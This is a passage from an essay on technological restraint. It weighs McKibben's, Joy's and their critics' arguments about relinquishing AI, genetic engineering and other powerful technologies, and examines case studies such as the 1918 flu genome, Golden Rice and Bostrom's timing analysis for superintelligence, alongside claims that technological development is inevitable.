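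Daly objected that logic does not rule out extinction, so wanting the game to continue is an ethical judgement. He is right, but this hardly weakens McKibben's argument, since most people share that judgement. The imperative to keep the game human is more open to dispute. Someone who favours enhancement could say that trying to overcome limits is as human as anything people do, so McKibben needs an independent reason for drawing the line where he does.

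McKibben said in 2019 that he worried less about AI running out of control than about what would follow if it worked as intended, which he called "the supplanting of human beings as the measure of meaning in the world". He had also changed his mind about what leads people to restrain themselves. At 27 he thought people would read his book and change. By the time of *Falter* he was mostly building movements, and he wanted opposition to human genetic engineering to start before a powerful industry formed around it.

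### Data centres, AI and solar power

That industry now exists in AI, and in early 2026 McKibben supported a moratorium on new data centres. In *My native intelligence considers AI data centers*, he argued that people should pause before remaking society and putting far more carbon into the atmosphere. If society decided it actually wanted the technology, the pause would end and developers would have to supply their own new clean energy. He admitted it was unclear whether such a pause was possible.

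McKibben was more hopeful that September, after leaders of AI companies spoke in favour of slowing down. McKibben (2026) wrote in *The Two Horsemen, Riding in Formation* that nothing like this had happened in forty years of the climate fight. He credited local opponents of data centres and young employees who had spoken out about the danger. He also described a data centre as a device for burning natural gas. He quoted a Bloomberg forecast that data centres' daily use of gas for electricity will grow by 15 billion cubic feet in the decade to 2035. That increase is more than any country now uses except China, Russia, Iran and the United States.

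The climate argument against AI is nevertheless open to challenge. A week later, in *Hold my (warm) beer*, McKibben (2026) quoted former vice-president Al Gore's point that uncovered landfills produce several times the emissions of all AI data centres. He replied "Fair enough" but noted that data centres used about 23% of the electricity sold in Oregon in 2025. He also cited a study by two former Microsoft employees, who estimated that oil companies' use of AI to produce more oil and gas could cause 3.3 to 13.3 times as much climate pollution as powering the data centres. Cleaner electricity and a ban on selling AI to oil companies would remove most of these objections, so the objections support conditions on AI more than an end to it.

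On 6 October, McKibben went further in *A human environmentalism*, listing pollution, lost jobs and the risk of billions of deaths as good reasons "to pull the plug on this technology, to the extent we still can". He then returned to the argument of *Enough*, writing that people "have been defined by our limitations, and our struggles against them", and that AI companies promise to remove those limitations. His deliberately trivial example is software that produces imitation New Yorker cartoons. He also quoted a joint letter in which leading mathematicians wrote that years of training have traditionally produced understanding and new questions as well as answers. McKibben does not see why anyone needs the answers faster, since people had already escaped poverty by the billion and invented the solar panel using their own minds.

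AI does not change a person's genes, so it does not raise the problem of consent in the same way. People still play chess for pleasure long after computers became better at it, which suggests that an activity can keep its meaning after machines surpass people at it. McKibben's argument is stronger for paid work. A cartoonist who can no longer sell cartoons may be unable to spend most of the day drawing them, and a student who never struggles with a proof may never learn to come up with one. But the threshold has become vague. A one-sentence law can forbid heritable changes to embryos, whereas McKibben's complaints about AI range from software that offers to write his letters to systems that might kill everyone.

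By contrast, McKibben wants solar power to spread as fast as possible. In Harvard ALI Social Impact Review's *Here Comes the Sun*, he said that the speed of this change over the next four or five years is what matters. The activist Max Wilbert attacks him for this in *How to Stop Worrying and Love the Bulldozer*. Wilbert, who protested against a lithium mine in Nevada, thinks that an industrial economy would still do the same damage if it changed its energy source.

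McKibben's support for solar power is consistent with his own test, because a solar panel does not change what a person is. He also presents the switch to solar as giving something up. In El Español's *Bill McKibben, activista* (2026), he recalled that Darwin considered fire and language the distinctive marks of the human species, and joked that doing without one of them would be a great advance. But people who replace coal with something cheaper expect to gain, so they are not practising restraint in the strict sense.

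### From some people to humanity

McKibben's own field is the hardest test of his claim that humans can decide they have enough. He has warned about fossil fuels since 1989, so people have had decades to decide that they had burned enough. The shift away from them came mainly after the price of solar panels fell by 90% in a decade. Even now, China and the United States depend on fossil fuels for about 80% of the energy they consume, according to *How Bill McKibben Lost the Plot* in The New Atlantis. McKibben blames the industry's political power instead of human nature. He may be right, but if a determined industry can block restraint for decades, people's capacity for it is not enough to show that humanity can refrain in practice.

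The argument also has a logical gap, because many individual refusals do not guarantee that everyone will refuse. Suppose that 1,000 laboratories could build some forbidden device and that each, deciding independently, has a 99.9% chance of holding back in a given year. The chance that all of them hold back is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. Laws and professional disapproval can improve these odds because they stop the decisions from being independent. Moving from restraint by some people to restraint by humanity therefore depends on institutions, and McKibben's answer in *Enough* was that politics already gives people a way to choose between competing ideas.

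Bailey rejects that answer because he thinks birth, disease and death are private matters that nobody should vote on. Voters also might not choose restraint. McKibben's book cites a 1993 poll in which 43% of Americans said they would use genetic engineering simply to improve their children's looks or intelligence.

People who enjoy refraining may also be a poor guide to everyone else. The Nation's *Bill McKibben* quotes him admitting that he turns inconvenience into a pleasure, which becomes "the fuel for my own sense of superiority". In a February post, McKibben praised Mervin Raudabaugh, an 86-year-old Pennsylvania farmer who turned down $15 million for his farms from a data-centre developer and accepted $2 million from a land conservancy instead. Raudabaugh saved the farms but probably did not stop the data centre, since developers often apply in four or five places at once, as McKibben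 explains in the same post.

The number of people who must refrain depends on the harm. A couple who decline to engineer their child protect that child from the harms McKibben fears engineering would do to it, even if their neighbours go ahead. But a rich minority could create inequality by engineering their children while everyone else held back. And if an AI system could kill billions of people, a single developer who carried on would be enough to create that danger.

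## The case against giving up powerful technologies

Many of Joy's critics think that giving up powerful technologies would be a mistake even if every laboratory, company and government kept its promise to do so. They argue that people would lose more by going without the technology than they would gain in safety, and that there are better ways to deal with the danger.

### Kurzweil and More

Kurzweil shared much of Joy's view of the dangers, but he argued in his 2000 reply that broad relinquishment would abandon treatments for disease and ways out of poverty. He thought only a worldwide totalitarian system could enforce it, and that even this would fail because some researchers would continue in secret. Responsible scientists, having stopped their work, would lack the knowledge to defend anyone.

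His fine-grained alternative would forbid particular designs. Nanotechnologists, for example, could agree not to build machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment, while continuing with everything else. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle proposed machines that can copy themselves only while a central source broadcasts the instructions. Drexler wanted machines that fail without an ingredient that is rare in nature.

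Kurzweil's main evidence that defences could work was the history of computer viruses. Antivirus software had kept the damage far below the benefits of computer networks, despite predictions that viruses would destroy the networks. The comparison may be too hopeful for biology, because a software company can send a repair to millions of computers in a day, and owners can restore a wiped machine from a backup. Kurzweil answered that people would work much harder on defences against something deadly. They probably would, but a vaccine would still take months to test and manufacture.

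Max More's objection to relinquishment was mainly moral. In *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future*, he compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because belief requires little sacrifice and might win them eternal life. Joy's version works only if giving up the technologies also requires little sacrifice. In More's view, the sacrifice was enormous, since billions of people were ill or hungry and the technologies might help them. He called ageing and death a "serial extinction" that people tolerate because it happens one person at a time.

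The losses from relinquishment would have varied greatly by field. Giving up genetic engineering in 2000 would have deprived the world of the main COVID-19 vaccines and the gene-editing treatment for sickle-cell disease that British regulators approved in 2023. Molecular assemblers still do not exist, so the world would have lost nothing so far by giving them up. More was right that Joy underestimated the losses, but More counted some benefits that have not arrived.

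More also wrote that relinquishment might be wrong even if it improved humanity's odds of survival, because he valued the search for knowledge and the overcoming of human limits above mere survival. This position is consistent but hard to act on for other people, because anyone who risks extinction to overcome present limits imposes that risk on everyone else.

### Brown and Duguid on adaptation

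In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000), John Seely Brown, then chief scientist at Xerox, and the researcher Paul Duguid accused Joy of tunnel vision. They thought he had projected the technology forward while assuming that people, laws and institutions would stay as they were. Thomas Malthus had made a similar mistake two centuries earlier when he predicted that population would outrun the food supply, as had H. G. Wells when he expected machines to crush society. In practice, technology and society change each other. Brown and Duguid credited Malthus and Wells with helping to prevent the futures they predicted, because people heard the warnings and responded.

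One of Brown and Duguid's examples was genetically modified food, which had seemed unstoppable until public resistance forced the companies to retreat. This example fits poorly with using their argument against restraint, because society adapted by refusing the technology. If warnings and refusals are part of how people adjust to technology, Joy was doing what Brown and Duguid thought useful when he wrote his essay.

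Brown and Duguid's argument about adaptation works best for harms that build up slowly or happen repeatedly. Cities introduced traffic rules after cars had killed people, and the survivors benefited. But a plague might kill too many people before anyone could learn from it. Brown and Duguid gave a good reason to distrust Joy's dates and his sense of inevitability, but they did not show that adaptation would always be quick enough.

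### The 1918 influenza genome

In October 2005, scientists announced that they had reconstructed the influenza virus that killed about 50 million people in 1918, and the US health department published its full genome in a public database. Within days, Kurzweil called for the genome's removal, according to KurzweilAI's *Ray Kurzweil calls for 1918 flu genome to be ‘un-published’* (2005). A week later, he and Joy co-wrote an article for the *New York Times*.

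Kurzweil and Joy (2005), in *A recipe for destruction*, called the genome of the 1918 influenza virus "essentially the design of a weapon of mass destruction". They argued that publishing it was more dangerous than publishing the plans of an atomic bomb, because a virus needs no plutonium and could kill far more people. The journal *Science* had required the full sequence to be published as a condition of printing the research. Kurzweil and Joy wanted researchers to publish individual findings, such as a mutation that might explain the virus's severity, but to share the whole sequence only with scientists who gave suitable security assurances. They also called for international agreements among scientific organisations and "a new Manhattan Project" to develop defences (quoted in Foresight Institute, *Kurzweil, Joy protest risky natural nanomachine recipe publication*).

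Joy had rejected shields in 2000 but now wanted a crash programme to build them. He also gave an example of the knowledge people should limit, which he had previously left open. Kurzweil accepted that fine-grained relinquishment could include withholding a scientific result. Their dispute was therefore narrower than it had looked. Both wanted to continue biological research, restrict its most dangerous products and fund protection, but they still disagreed about how much of a field someone might have to close.

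The researchers who favoured publication also argued that the genome would help scientists detect and resist future pandemics. The genome stayed public, and there is no known case of anyone making a weapon from it. Kurzweil and Joy did not foresee which defence would matter most. They named RNA interference, a way of silencing genes, which has since produced drugs for inherited diseases and high cholesterol, but the technique that mattered in the 2020 pandemic was messenger-RNA vaccination.

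### Precaution against precaution

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a more general objection to rules that put safety first. The strong form of the precautionary principle requires governments to act even on speculative evidence. Sunstein argued that it gives no guidance, because action and inaction both carry possible harms, and so it forbids every option, including the precaution itself. A strict drug regulator that keeps dangerous medicines off the market also keeps useful ones from patients. Closing a nuclear plant may mean burning more coal, and slowing a vaccine trial protects volunteers while others catch the disease.

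Sunstein explained why people seldom notice this. They pay attention to vivid or recent dangers, weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, and tend to assume that nature is benign. A child harmed by a new crop would make the news, but so many children go blind from lack of vitamin A that one more case gets little attention.

Sunstein's objection is damaging to Jonas, who treated the mere possibility of the worst outcome as decisive. It is less damaging to Joy, who claimed that one danger was much larger and more likely than the others. Joy could be wrong about that, but to meet the objection he only has to compare the dangers.

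### Golden Rice

Joy approved of golden rice, so it is a test of caution in general more than of his own proposal. The rice contains beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Researchers made a prototype in 1999 and hoped to have commercial varieties by 2002. *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) estimated that a decade's delay had led to the loss of about 1.4 million years of healthy life in India.

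Wesseler and Zilberman measured harm in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), each of which is a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death, so their figure is not a count of deaths. An earlier study had put India's burden from vitamin A deficiency at about 2.3 million DALYs a year, and they used its pessimistic scenario for how much of this the rice would prevent. They discounted future benefits by 3% a year. On these assumptions, a launch in 2002 would save 5.57 million DALYs over the life of the programme, and a launch in 2012 would save 4.14 million. The difference is 1.42 million, or 2.04 million without discounting. This is the loss from delaying the whole programme by ten years, and some of it would come after 2012 because farmers take time to adopt a new seed.

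The economists then asked how large a hidden cost the Indian government must have seen in approving the rice. If approval is hard to undo and better information is on its way, waiting has a value of its own. They assumed a 50% chance that the government's fears would prove groundless, and an average wait of ten years to find out, which means a 0.1 chance of an answer in any year. Under their formula, waiting makes sense only if the feared cost exceeds this share of the rice's net value:

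(0.02955 + 0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.02955 + 0.1) = 0.61

With each disability-adjusted life year valued at $500, Golden Rice had a net value of $2.76 billion, so its feared cost had to be at least $1.7 billion to explain the delay in introducing it. Wesseler and Zilberman called this feared cost a measure of the opposition's power. But the calculation would give the same answer whatever had caused the delay, so it cannot show that the opponents caused it.

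The main doubt about the estimate concerns its starting date. Scientific American's *Golden Rice Opponents Should Be Held Accountable for Health Problems* repeated it and described golden rice as ready except for regulatory approval. The anthropologist Glenn Stone and others replied that breeders had not finished developing the rice. In 2017 Indian researchers led by Haritha Bollinedi reported that when they bred one version into Swarna, a popular Indian rice, the plants were stunted, with pale leaves and small heads of grain. The inserted DNA had disrupted one of the rice's own genes.

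*Golden Rice* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2016) answered that regulation was partly to blame for the slow breeding. Because regulators approve each genetic insertion separately, breeders picked one and crossed it into local varieties, when they might have tried many at once. This explanation is plausible, and it fits the failure with Swarna quite well. It also means nobody can say how much of the ten years a lighter system would have saved. The paper also addressed the objection that vitamin supplements could do the same job, replying that deficiency persisted in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa and that the alternatives would probably cost more. The 1.4 million is best read as the loss from a ten-year delay if the rice would have worked in 2002, which is very uncertain.

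The Philippines issued a permit for commercial growing of Golden Rice in July 2021, but the Court of Appeals revoked it in April 2024, according to PhilRice, the government institute that develops the crop there. The Philippine News Agency's *CA issues Writ of Kalikasan vs. Golden Rice, Bt Eggplant* reported that the judges relied on the constitutional right to health and on protecting the environment. Greenpeace and Masipag, a Philippine group of farmers and scientists, were among those who brought the case. PhilRice appealed, and the Supreme Court was still reviewing the ruling in December 2025, according to the Manila Bulletin's *Philippines genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025).

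The court asked for care, as Joy had. Any fine-grained policy is hard to carry out because regulators and judges must treat a vitamin-enriched rice differently from a dangerous microbe. The Golden Rice case suggests that they may not, and that people with little political influence can suffer as a result.

### Building defences first

Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development in a 2002 paper, *Existential Risks*. He doubted that anyone could block a feasible and useful technology forever, so he asked in what order technologies should arrive. Suppose a means of making new plagues is ten years away and a good defence is fifteen years away, leaving people exposed for five years. Slowing the dangerous work by two years and speeding up the defence by three would close the gap without giving up either technology.

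Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made the idea popular again. His essay *My techno-optimism* (2023) was partly a response to the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wanted technology in general to accelerate. Buterin preferred what he called d/acc, in which the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential. He wanted faster work on air filtration, vaccines, secure software and tools that help people judge what is true. He also made the political argument that where defence is easy, as in the mountains of Switzerland, people can stay safe without a powerful ruler.

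Buterin's d/acc programme began as an alternative to restraint, but in *d/acc: one year later* (2025) he accepted that defences might not be ready before superintelligent AI arrived. He suggested legal liability for harm and, if that proved too weak, a way to impose a moratorium by cutting the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would need fresh signatures from several international bodies every week to keep running, and the signatures would work for all the chips or none.

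Defensive work is often hard to recognise in advance. The genome of the 1918 flu virus could help someone make a vaccine or a weapon. Software that finds security holes helps whoever runs it first. Even a purely defensive system can be threatening, since a country that can stop its enemy's missiles may feel freer to attack. A useful test is whether a technology still protects people when the attacker has it too. An air filter still protects a school if a terrorist also owns one, but the same is not true of a program that finds security holes. This test supports spending on filters, protective masks and vaccine factories. It is much less helpful for basic research, because nobody yet knows how the results will be used.

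### The cost of delay

Andreessen put the case against slowing down bluntly in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), claiming that any deceleration of AI would cost lives and that deaths the missing AI could have prevented were a form of murder. Bostrom gives a more careful version in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, because about 170,000 people already die every day.

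His simplest calculation assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence arrived safely and medicine then kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching at once increases average life expectancy as long as

(1 − risk of universal death) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97%. At a risk of 97% the average is 42 years, made up of a 3% chance of a vast lifespan and a 97% chance of immediate death. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall to about 33%.

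Launching immediately is not the only alternative to never launching, so Bostrom also calculates how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk. His basic formula, which leaves out discounting and any improvement in the quality of life, gives these delays:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
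| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Waiting is pointless if safety research progresses slowly, and it need not last long if the research progresses quickly. Bostrom's fuller models account for people's reluctance to gamble with their lives and for safety research that speeds up once researchers can study the finished system. In these models, the best course is often to reach a finished system quickly and then pause for months or a few years. He warns that a badly run pause could push work into military projects or become a permanent ban, and he says his analysis does not by itself support any policy.

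Whether the risk is worth taking depends almost entirely on whose interests count. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only people who already exist. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) found that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, though selfish actors should accept more. Bostrom had argued for far more caution in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), where he calculated that if all possible future people count equally, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. In the preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that he had left that side of the question for later work, which might never get done.

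The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, read Bostrom's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* as an argument for acceleration and called that position abhorrent in present circumstances. A critic on the online forum LessWrong predicted that people would quote the paper's surgery comparison and forget its assumptions. Bostrom replied there that the interests of existing people might be part of a sound view, but that he would not endorse them as the whole of it.

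The surgery comparison also obscures a problem of consent. A patient chooses an operation for himself, and his children survive if it fails. A company that launches superintelligence makes the choice for everyone, including healthy young people who would prefer to wait. Bostrom acknowledges that the old, the sick and the poor have more reason to hurry. Wesseler and Zilberman's trouble with their starting date also applies here, because the harm from delay depends on what the technology would have done and when. A 1,400-year lifespan is a far more speculative benefit than vitamin A in rice.

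### Irreversible harm

People who agree with Joy can accept that some people will die because of delay and still think that releasing something dangerous is the worse mistake. A society that waits too long can change its mind later, but it may be unable to take back a self-copying organism, or the instructions for making one, after releasing it. Joy wrote of ideas that "Once they are out, they are out", and he and Kurzweil admitted in 2005 that withdrawing the influenza genome was like gathering horses back into the barn. Joy also thought that nobody should pursue near-immortality without considering the extra risk of extinction that comes with it.

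Delay also does irreversible harm. Wesseler and Zilberman classed about 74% of Golden Rice's health benefits as irreversible, because a child who dies or goes blind for lack of vitamin A cannot be helped later. Irreversibility alone therefore does not favour restraint. Joy's argument also depends on the point that extinction would leave nobody to recover, whereas the survivors of a delay can still build the technology. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein argued that it can be worth giving something up to keep options open, provided that people also count the irreversible losses that precaution causes.

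How much benefit a society should give up by declining to build a technology depends on how hard the technology would be to withdraw. A pathogen's genome sequence can spread around the world in an afternoon, and would then be hard to withdraw. Farmers can stop planting a rice variety they regret, although some of its genes may already have spread to neighbouring fields.

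## Is technological development inevitable?

Weighing the cost of giving up a technology makes sense only if people are able to give it up. Kurzweil thought that the technologies Joy feared would come whatever anyone decided. Writers who call technological development inevitable may mean any of three things:

- Someone will eventually build every feasible technology.
- Broad capabilities, such as flight or long-distance communication, will arrive, although choice and luck affect when they come and in what form.
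- Competition favours societies that adopt powerful technologies, so the others must copy them or lose out.

"Technological determinism" also commonly refers to the doctrine that technology is the main cause of social change (Chandler 1995). Chandler, a media theorist, reports that the economist Thorstein Veblen apparently coined the term. This doctrine doesn't imply that technological development is inevitable, since someone can believe that cars remade cities and still think that people could have rejected cars.

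### Ellul and Kelly

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul came close to claiming that people will build whatever they can. His book *The Technological Society* (1954) is about "technique", his term for all the methods people have worked out rationally for the sake of efficiency, from machines to office procedures and propaganda. He thought techniques multiply almost by themselves, because each one causes problems that people solve with more techniques, and that nobody really chooses between methods once one is clearly more efficient. His motto for the whole process was a remark about the atomic bomb, that it was necessary because it was possible. Yet he denied being a fatalist, and wrote that events would take this course if people gave up responsibility for them.

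Efficiency determines which technologies people adopt less than Ellul supposed. *Counterfactual History and the History of Technology* (Schatzberg, 2014) describes how metal replaced wood in high-performance military aircraft in the mid-1930s. A few dissenters kept working with wood, using new synthetic glues. When aluminium ran short in the Second World War, Britain built the wooden de Havilland Mosquito, one of the most successful combat aircraft of the war. Schatzberg concludes that engineers had preferred metal partly because it stood for progress. The case shows that people could choose between materials, but it does not suggest that they might have gone without aircraft.

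Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in *What Technology Wants* (2010) that if history ran again, much the same inventions would appear in much the same order. He meant general inventions, such as the electric light, and not particular versions, such as Edison's bulb. In his essay *Progression of the Inevitable*, he admitted that nobody can prove this without a time machine.

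The claim that someone will build every feasible technology is false if taken literally, because engineers could build many things that nobody wants. A determinist has to limit the claim to technologies that are worth building.

### Simultaneous invention

Kelly's main evidence is that several people often invent the same thing at about the same time. Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent in 1876, hours before his competitor Elisha Gray reached the patent office. The sociologists Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 such cases in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*. They concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any single inventor. One of their examples was the electric railway, which at least six people claimed to have invented independently. They thought somebody was bound to combine railways and electric motors once both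 existed.

In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), Brian Potter tried to estimate how common such coincidences are, which a list of examples cannot show. Starting from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions, he found multiple efforts behind 105 of about 190 inventions made between 1800 and 1970, counting even people who only described a mechanism that could plausibly have worked. In 72 cases, or 38%, more than one effort succeeded or came close. These figures are well below what Lemley claimed in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, that almost all significant new technologies have two or more independent inventors.

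Because both lists include only successful inventions, they also leave out the cases that matter most for restraint: devices that several people thought of and all declined to build. Simultaneous invention is good evidence that removing one inventor seldom stops an important invention, but it doesn't show much about what happens when everyone who could build something has the same reason not to.

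The sociologist Robert Merton argued in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators turn their attention to the problem. A law or a professional taboo can reduce how many investigators work on a problem, even though it cannot remove the knowledge they would use.

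### How much depends on chance

Path dependence means that early events, including accidents, affect where a process ends up. If technology is strongly path dependent, rerunning history might produce quite different machines.

*How common is independent discovery?*, by the economist Matt Clancy, reviews studies that estimate how often researchers duplicate each other's work. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said someone had beaten them to their current project. If they were on average halfway through, someone else would eventually finish first on about 2.5% of projects. In structural biology, where laboratories register each protein structure before publication, more than one team had worked on 2.9% of proteins. Formal disputes over who had invented something first affected only about 0.02% of American patents.

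Clancy used these rates to ask what would happen if the original discoverer had given up. Suppose that in any year there is a fixed chance that someone else makes the discovery. The chance that it is still missing after 20 years is then the chance of missing it in one year, multiplied by itself 20 times. The 200-year column extends his arithmetic:

| Chance of discovery in any year | Still undiscovered after 20 years | Still undiscovered after 200 years |
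|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | Almost 0% |
| 3% | 54% | 0.2% |
| 2% | 67% | 2% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 82% |

For a typical paper, the chance that anyone would replace it within two decades may be less than even. Clancy thinks the chance is much higher for discoveries that look important beforehand, and uses 10% a year as an illustration. The most popular group of proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. He concludes that the core of human knowledge is robust, but that more minor discoveries are not.

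Studies of divided scientific communities are consistent with this view. During the First World War, scientists cited papers from the enemy side far less than before, and the two sides' research topics diverged more each year. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole areas that Americans had barely explored. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years when he found that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on such questions. But renewed contact may not have greatly improved mathematics as a whole, perhaps because each side had already found most of the important ideas.

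Clancy, in *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, expects the major kinds of technology to turn up sooner or later, but expects policy to have a large effect on their timing, order and details. Nature has the same regularities wherever people start from, and inventors can look ahead, which biological evolution cannot. But there are so many ways to combine existing technologies that inventors have tried only some of them, and a technology that gets an early lead, often by accident, attracts more users and more research.

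Maas suggests in his Verfassungsblog essay that neural networks, the kind of software behind today's AI, may have been developed decades late because early money and attention went to symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules. They were still developed, and they now dominate the field.

This is discouraging for restraint, because people mostly want to restrain technologies whose importance they can foresee, and those belong to Clancy's trunk. But the yearly chance of discovery in the table depends on how many people are trying. A prohibition that lowered it from 10% to 0.1% would make discovery within 200 years unlikely instead of nearly certain.

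### Bostrom's completion conjecture

The most precise version of the claim about broad capabilities is the technological completion conjecture. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposed that people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology" unless scientific and technological development efforts effectively cease. He did not claim that this is certain.

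The conjecture is about capabilities, not particular devices. If governments banned one method of altering embryos, researchers might reach the same result by another. Bostrom also expects general progress in instruments and understanding to make neglected routes so easy that even a tiny effort would succeed. Reading the first human genome took an international project more than a decade, whereas a laboratory can now read one in about a day. On this reasoning, the 0.1% in the table would not stay fixed, and a prohibition would have to become stricter as the forbidden work became easier.

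Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach however long people tried. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though research in general continued. Permanent restraint would be an example of the second, so the conjecture cannot be used to prove that permanent restraint is impossible, because it already assumes this. A war that ended all research would not make the conjecture false, because the conjecture applies only if research continues.

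The conjecture also has no deadline, so no delay could refute it. Even a 50-year pause is compatible with it, and that might be all that supporters of restraint want. Bostrom also points out that obtaining a capability does not mean people will use it. *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?* (Eisikovits, 2024) recalls that smartphones had come to seem a fact of life when school districts across the United States began banning them to protect pupils' attention and mental health. Eisikovits adds that AI companies benefit when the public thinks their products are inevitable. This is a reason to examine the companies' evidence closely, but they could still be right.

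### Competition between societies

In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe offered an explanation of why technology might follow a fixed course. He called it military-economic adaptationism. Societies make different choices about which technologies and institutions to adopt, and some of those choices bring more wealth or military power. The societies that gain power conquer the others, outgrow them or frighten them into copying those choices. Eventually the surviving societies resemble each other, even if many of their people would have preferred to live differently.

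Dafoe's account allows inventors to have free will. He argued that determinists and their critics can both be right, depending on the scale at which they look. A historian who studies one factory over five years will find people arguing about which machine to buy, while one who compares all the great powers over three centuries will find that they all acquired steel, railways and artillery.

Competition selects only technologies that help a society compete. It puts heavy pressure on a government to match its rival's missiles, but hardly any to let parents choose a cheerful temperament for their baby. The pressure also depends on how close and hostile the rivals are. Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns faced few outside threats, so it could limit firearms for much longer than a state in central Europe could have.

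In *No True Scotland*, Maas gives examples of advanced technology failing to give societies a competitive advantage. The raiders known as the Sea Peoples helped bring down Bronze Age states with more advanced technology. Complicated supply chains sometimes made advanced states more vulnerable to ecological shocks, and societies without central bureaucracies prospered for long periods next to empires. Maas argues that nobody has found a principled reason to ignore such premodern cases. They show that more technology has not always meant more power. But they are a weak guide for a modern government whose neighbour has bombers, because the military gap between industrial and non-industrial states became far larger than any in the Bronze Age.

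### The technologies that were never built

Maas has also looked for counterexamples directly. By his own account, Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of technologies that people delayed, declined or abandoned. He calls the list preliminary and says many cases need much more investigation. He sorts the causes of long delays into six kinds:

| Cause of delay | Example | Was it restraint? |
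|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the opportunity | The flying shuttle | No |
| Uncertainty about the law | Mechanised sawmills in England | Borderline |
| Local cultural preferences | Early electric cars | No, if buyers simply liked petrol cars better |
| Government policy | Japanese limits on firearms | Possibly |
| Political or bureaucratic infighting | India's nuclear weapons and early Soviet long-range missiles | No |
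| Earlier choices drew money and attention elsewhere | Neural networks | No |

The last column applies the definition of restraint used here, and by that definition most kinds of delay seem to involve little restraint. The reasons Maas lists for outright abandonment are more likely to involve it. They include cost and doubts about feasibility, but also treaty commitments, international standing, public pressure and worry about risks.

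Maas nevertheless argues that people underestimate how often restraint has happened. Dangerous new weapons and failed arms treaties become famous, while weapons that nobody built get little attention. Some proposals left no public record, and later readers tend to dismiss the others as unworkable. In *No True Scotland*, Maas borrows a comparison from the historian Benjamin Breen, who wrote about wooden towers that the Kushan empire built near modern Peshawar in the second century. They were hundreds of feet high, taller than almost anything in Rome, but lightning burned them down and they were nearly forgotten. A cancelled plan is much easier to forget.

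The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, run by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collects cases under a narrower definition. An actor must have had reason to think it might gain substantial value from a technology, but not pursued it because of "concerns about downsides that wouldn’t directly affect that actor". A company that drops a product to spare strangers from harm qualifies, but not one that drops it for fear of being sued, because a lawsuit would harm the company itself. The definition is useful for AI because a developer could gain a great deal while other people carry most of the risk. However, it would exclude a government that gave up a weapon for fear of destroying its own country.

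### A test for real cases

Sceptics object that many of these technologies were never real temptations. If a machine would not have worked or would have lost money, its absence is no evidence that people can resist a machine that works and pays. A candidate has to meet four conditions to answer this objection:

1. The people deciding had good reason to believe the technology was feasible.
2. They expected it to pay, in money, power or something else they wanted.
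3. They had no better substitute for it.
4. They refused it because of the harm it would do or because of a principle.

The early electric car meets the first condition and, for a while, the second. American drivers could buy one in 1900, and it was quieter and cleaner than a petrol car and needed no hand cranking. But its heavy lead-acid battery limited it to short trips, and after 1912 the electric starter removed the nuisance of cranking a petrol car. Buyers preferred this substitute, and hardly anyone rejected electric cars because they did harm. Electric cars came back once batteries improved, and made up more than a fifth of new cars sold worldwide in 2024.

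The nuclear-powered aircraft is a closer case, because fear of harm did play a part. A bomber with a reactor on board might have stayed in the air for days, but a crash could have scattered radioactive material, and the shielding needed to protect the crew was extremely heavy. The United States ran jet engines on reactor heat on the ground and flew a bomber carrying a reactor that did not power it. President Kennedy cancelled the programme in 1961, after about 15 years and $1 billion, saying that a militarily useful aircraft was still a very remote prospect. By then, long-range missiles and bombers refuelled in the air could do most of the same work. The aircraft fails the second and third conditions, so it would probably have been cancelled even if nobody had worried about crashes.

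Teller's ten-gigaton bomb was probably feasible, since designers can make hydrogen bombs larger by adding stages. In 1961 the Soviet Union tested a bomb of about 50 megatons, which is one two-hundredth of the size. Teller's proposal alarmed some government advisers, who thought of the contamination it would cause, so it may meet the fourth condition. It does badly on the third. The radius that a blast destroys grows roughly with the cube root of the bomb's yield, and the area therefore grows with the yield to the power of two-thirds. A single ten-gigaton bomb would flatten about

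10,000^(2/3) ≈ 464

times the area that a one-megaton bomb would. Ten thousand separate one-megaton bombs have the same total yield but could flatten 10,000 times the area, or about 22 times as much as Teller's bomb. They would also fit in ordinary aircraft and missiles. A general who wanted to destroy an enemy had little reason to want the larger weapon.

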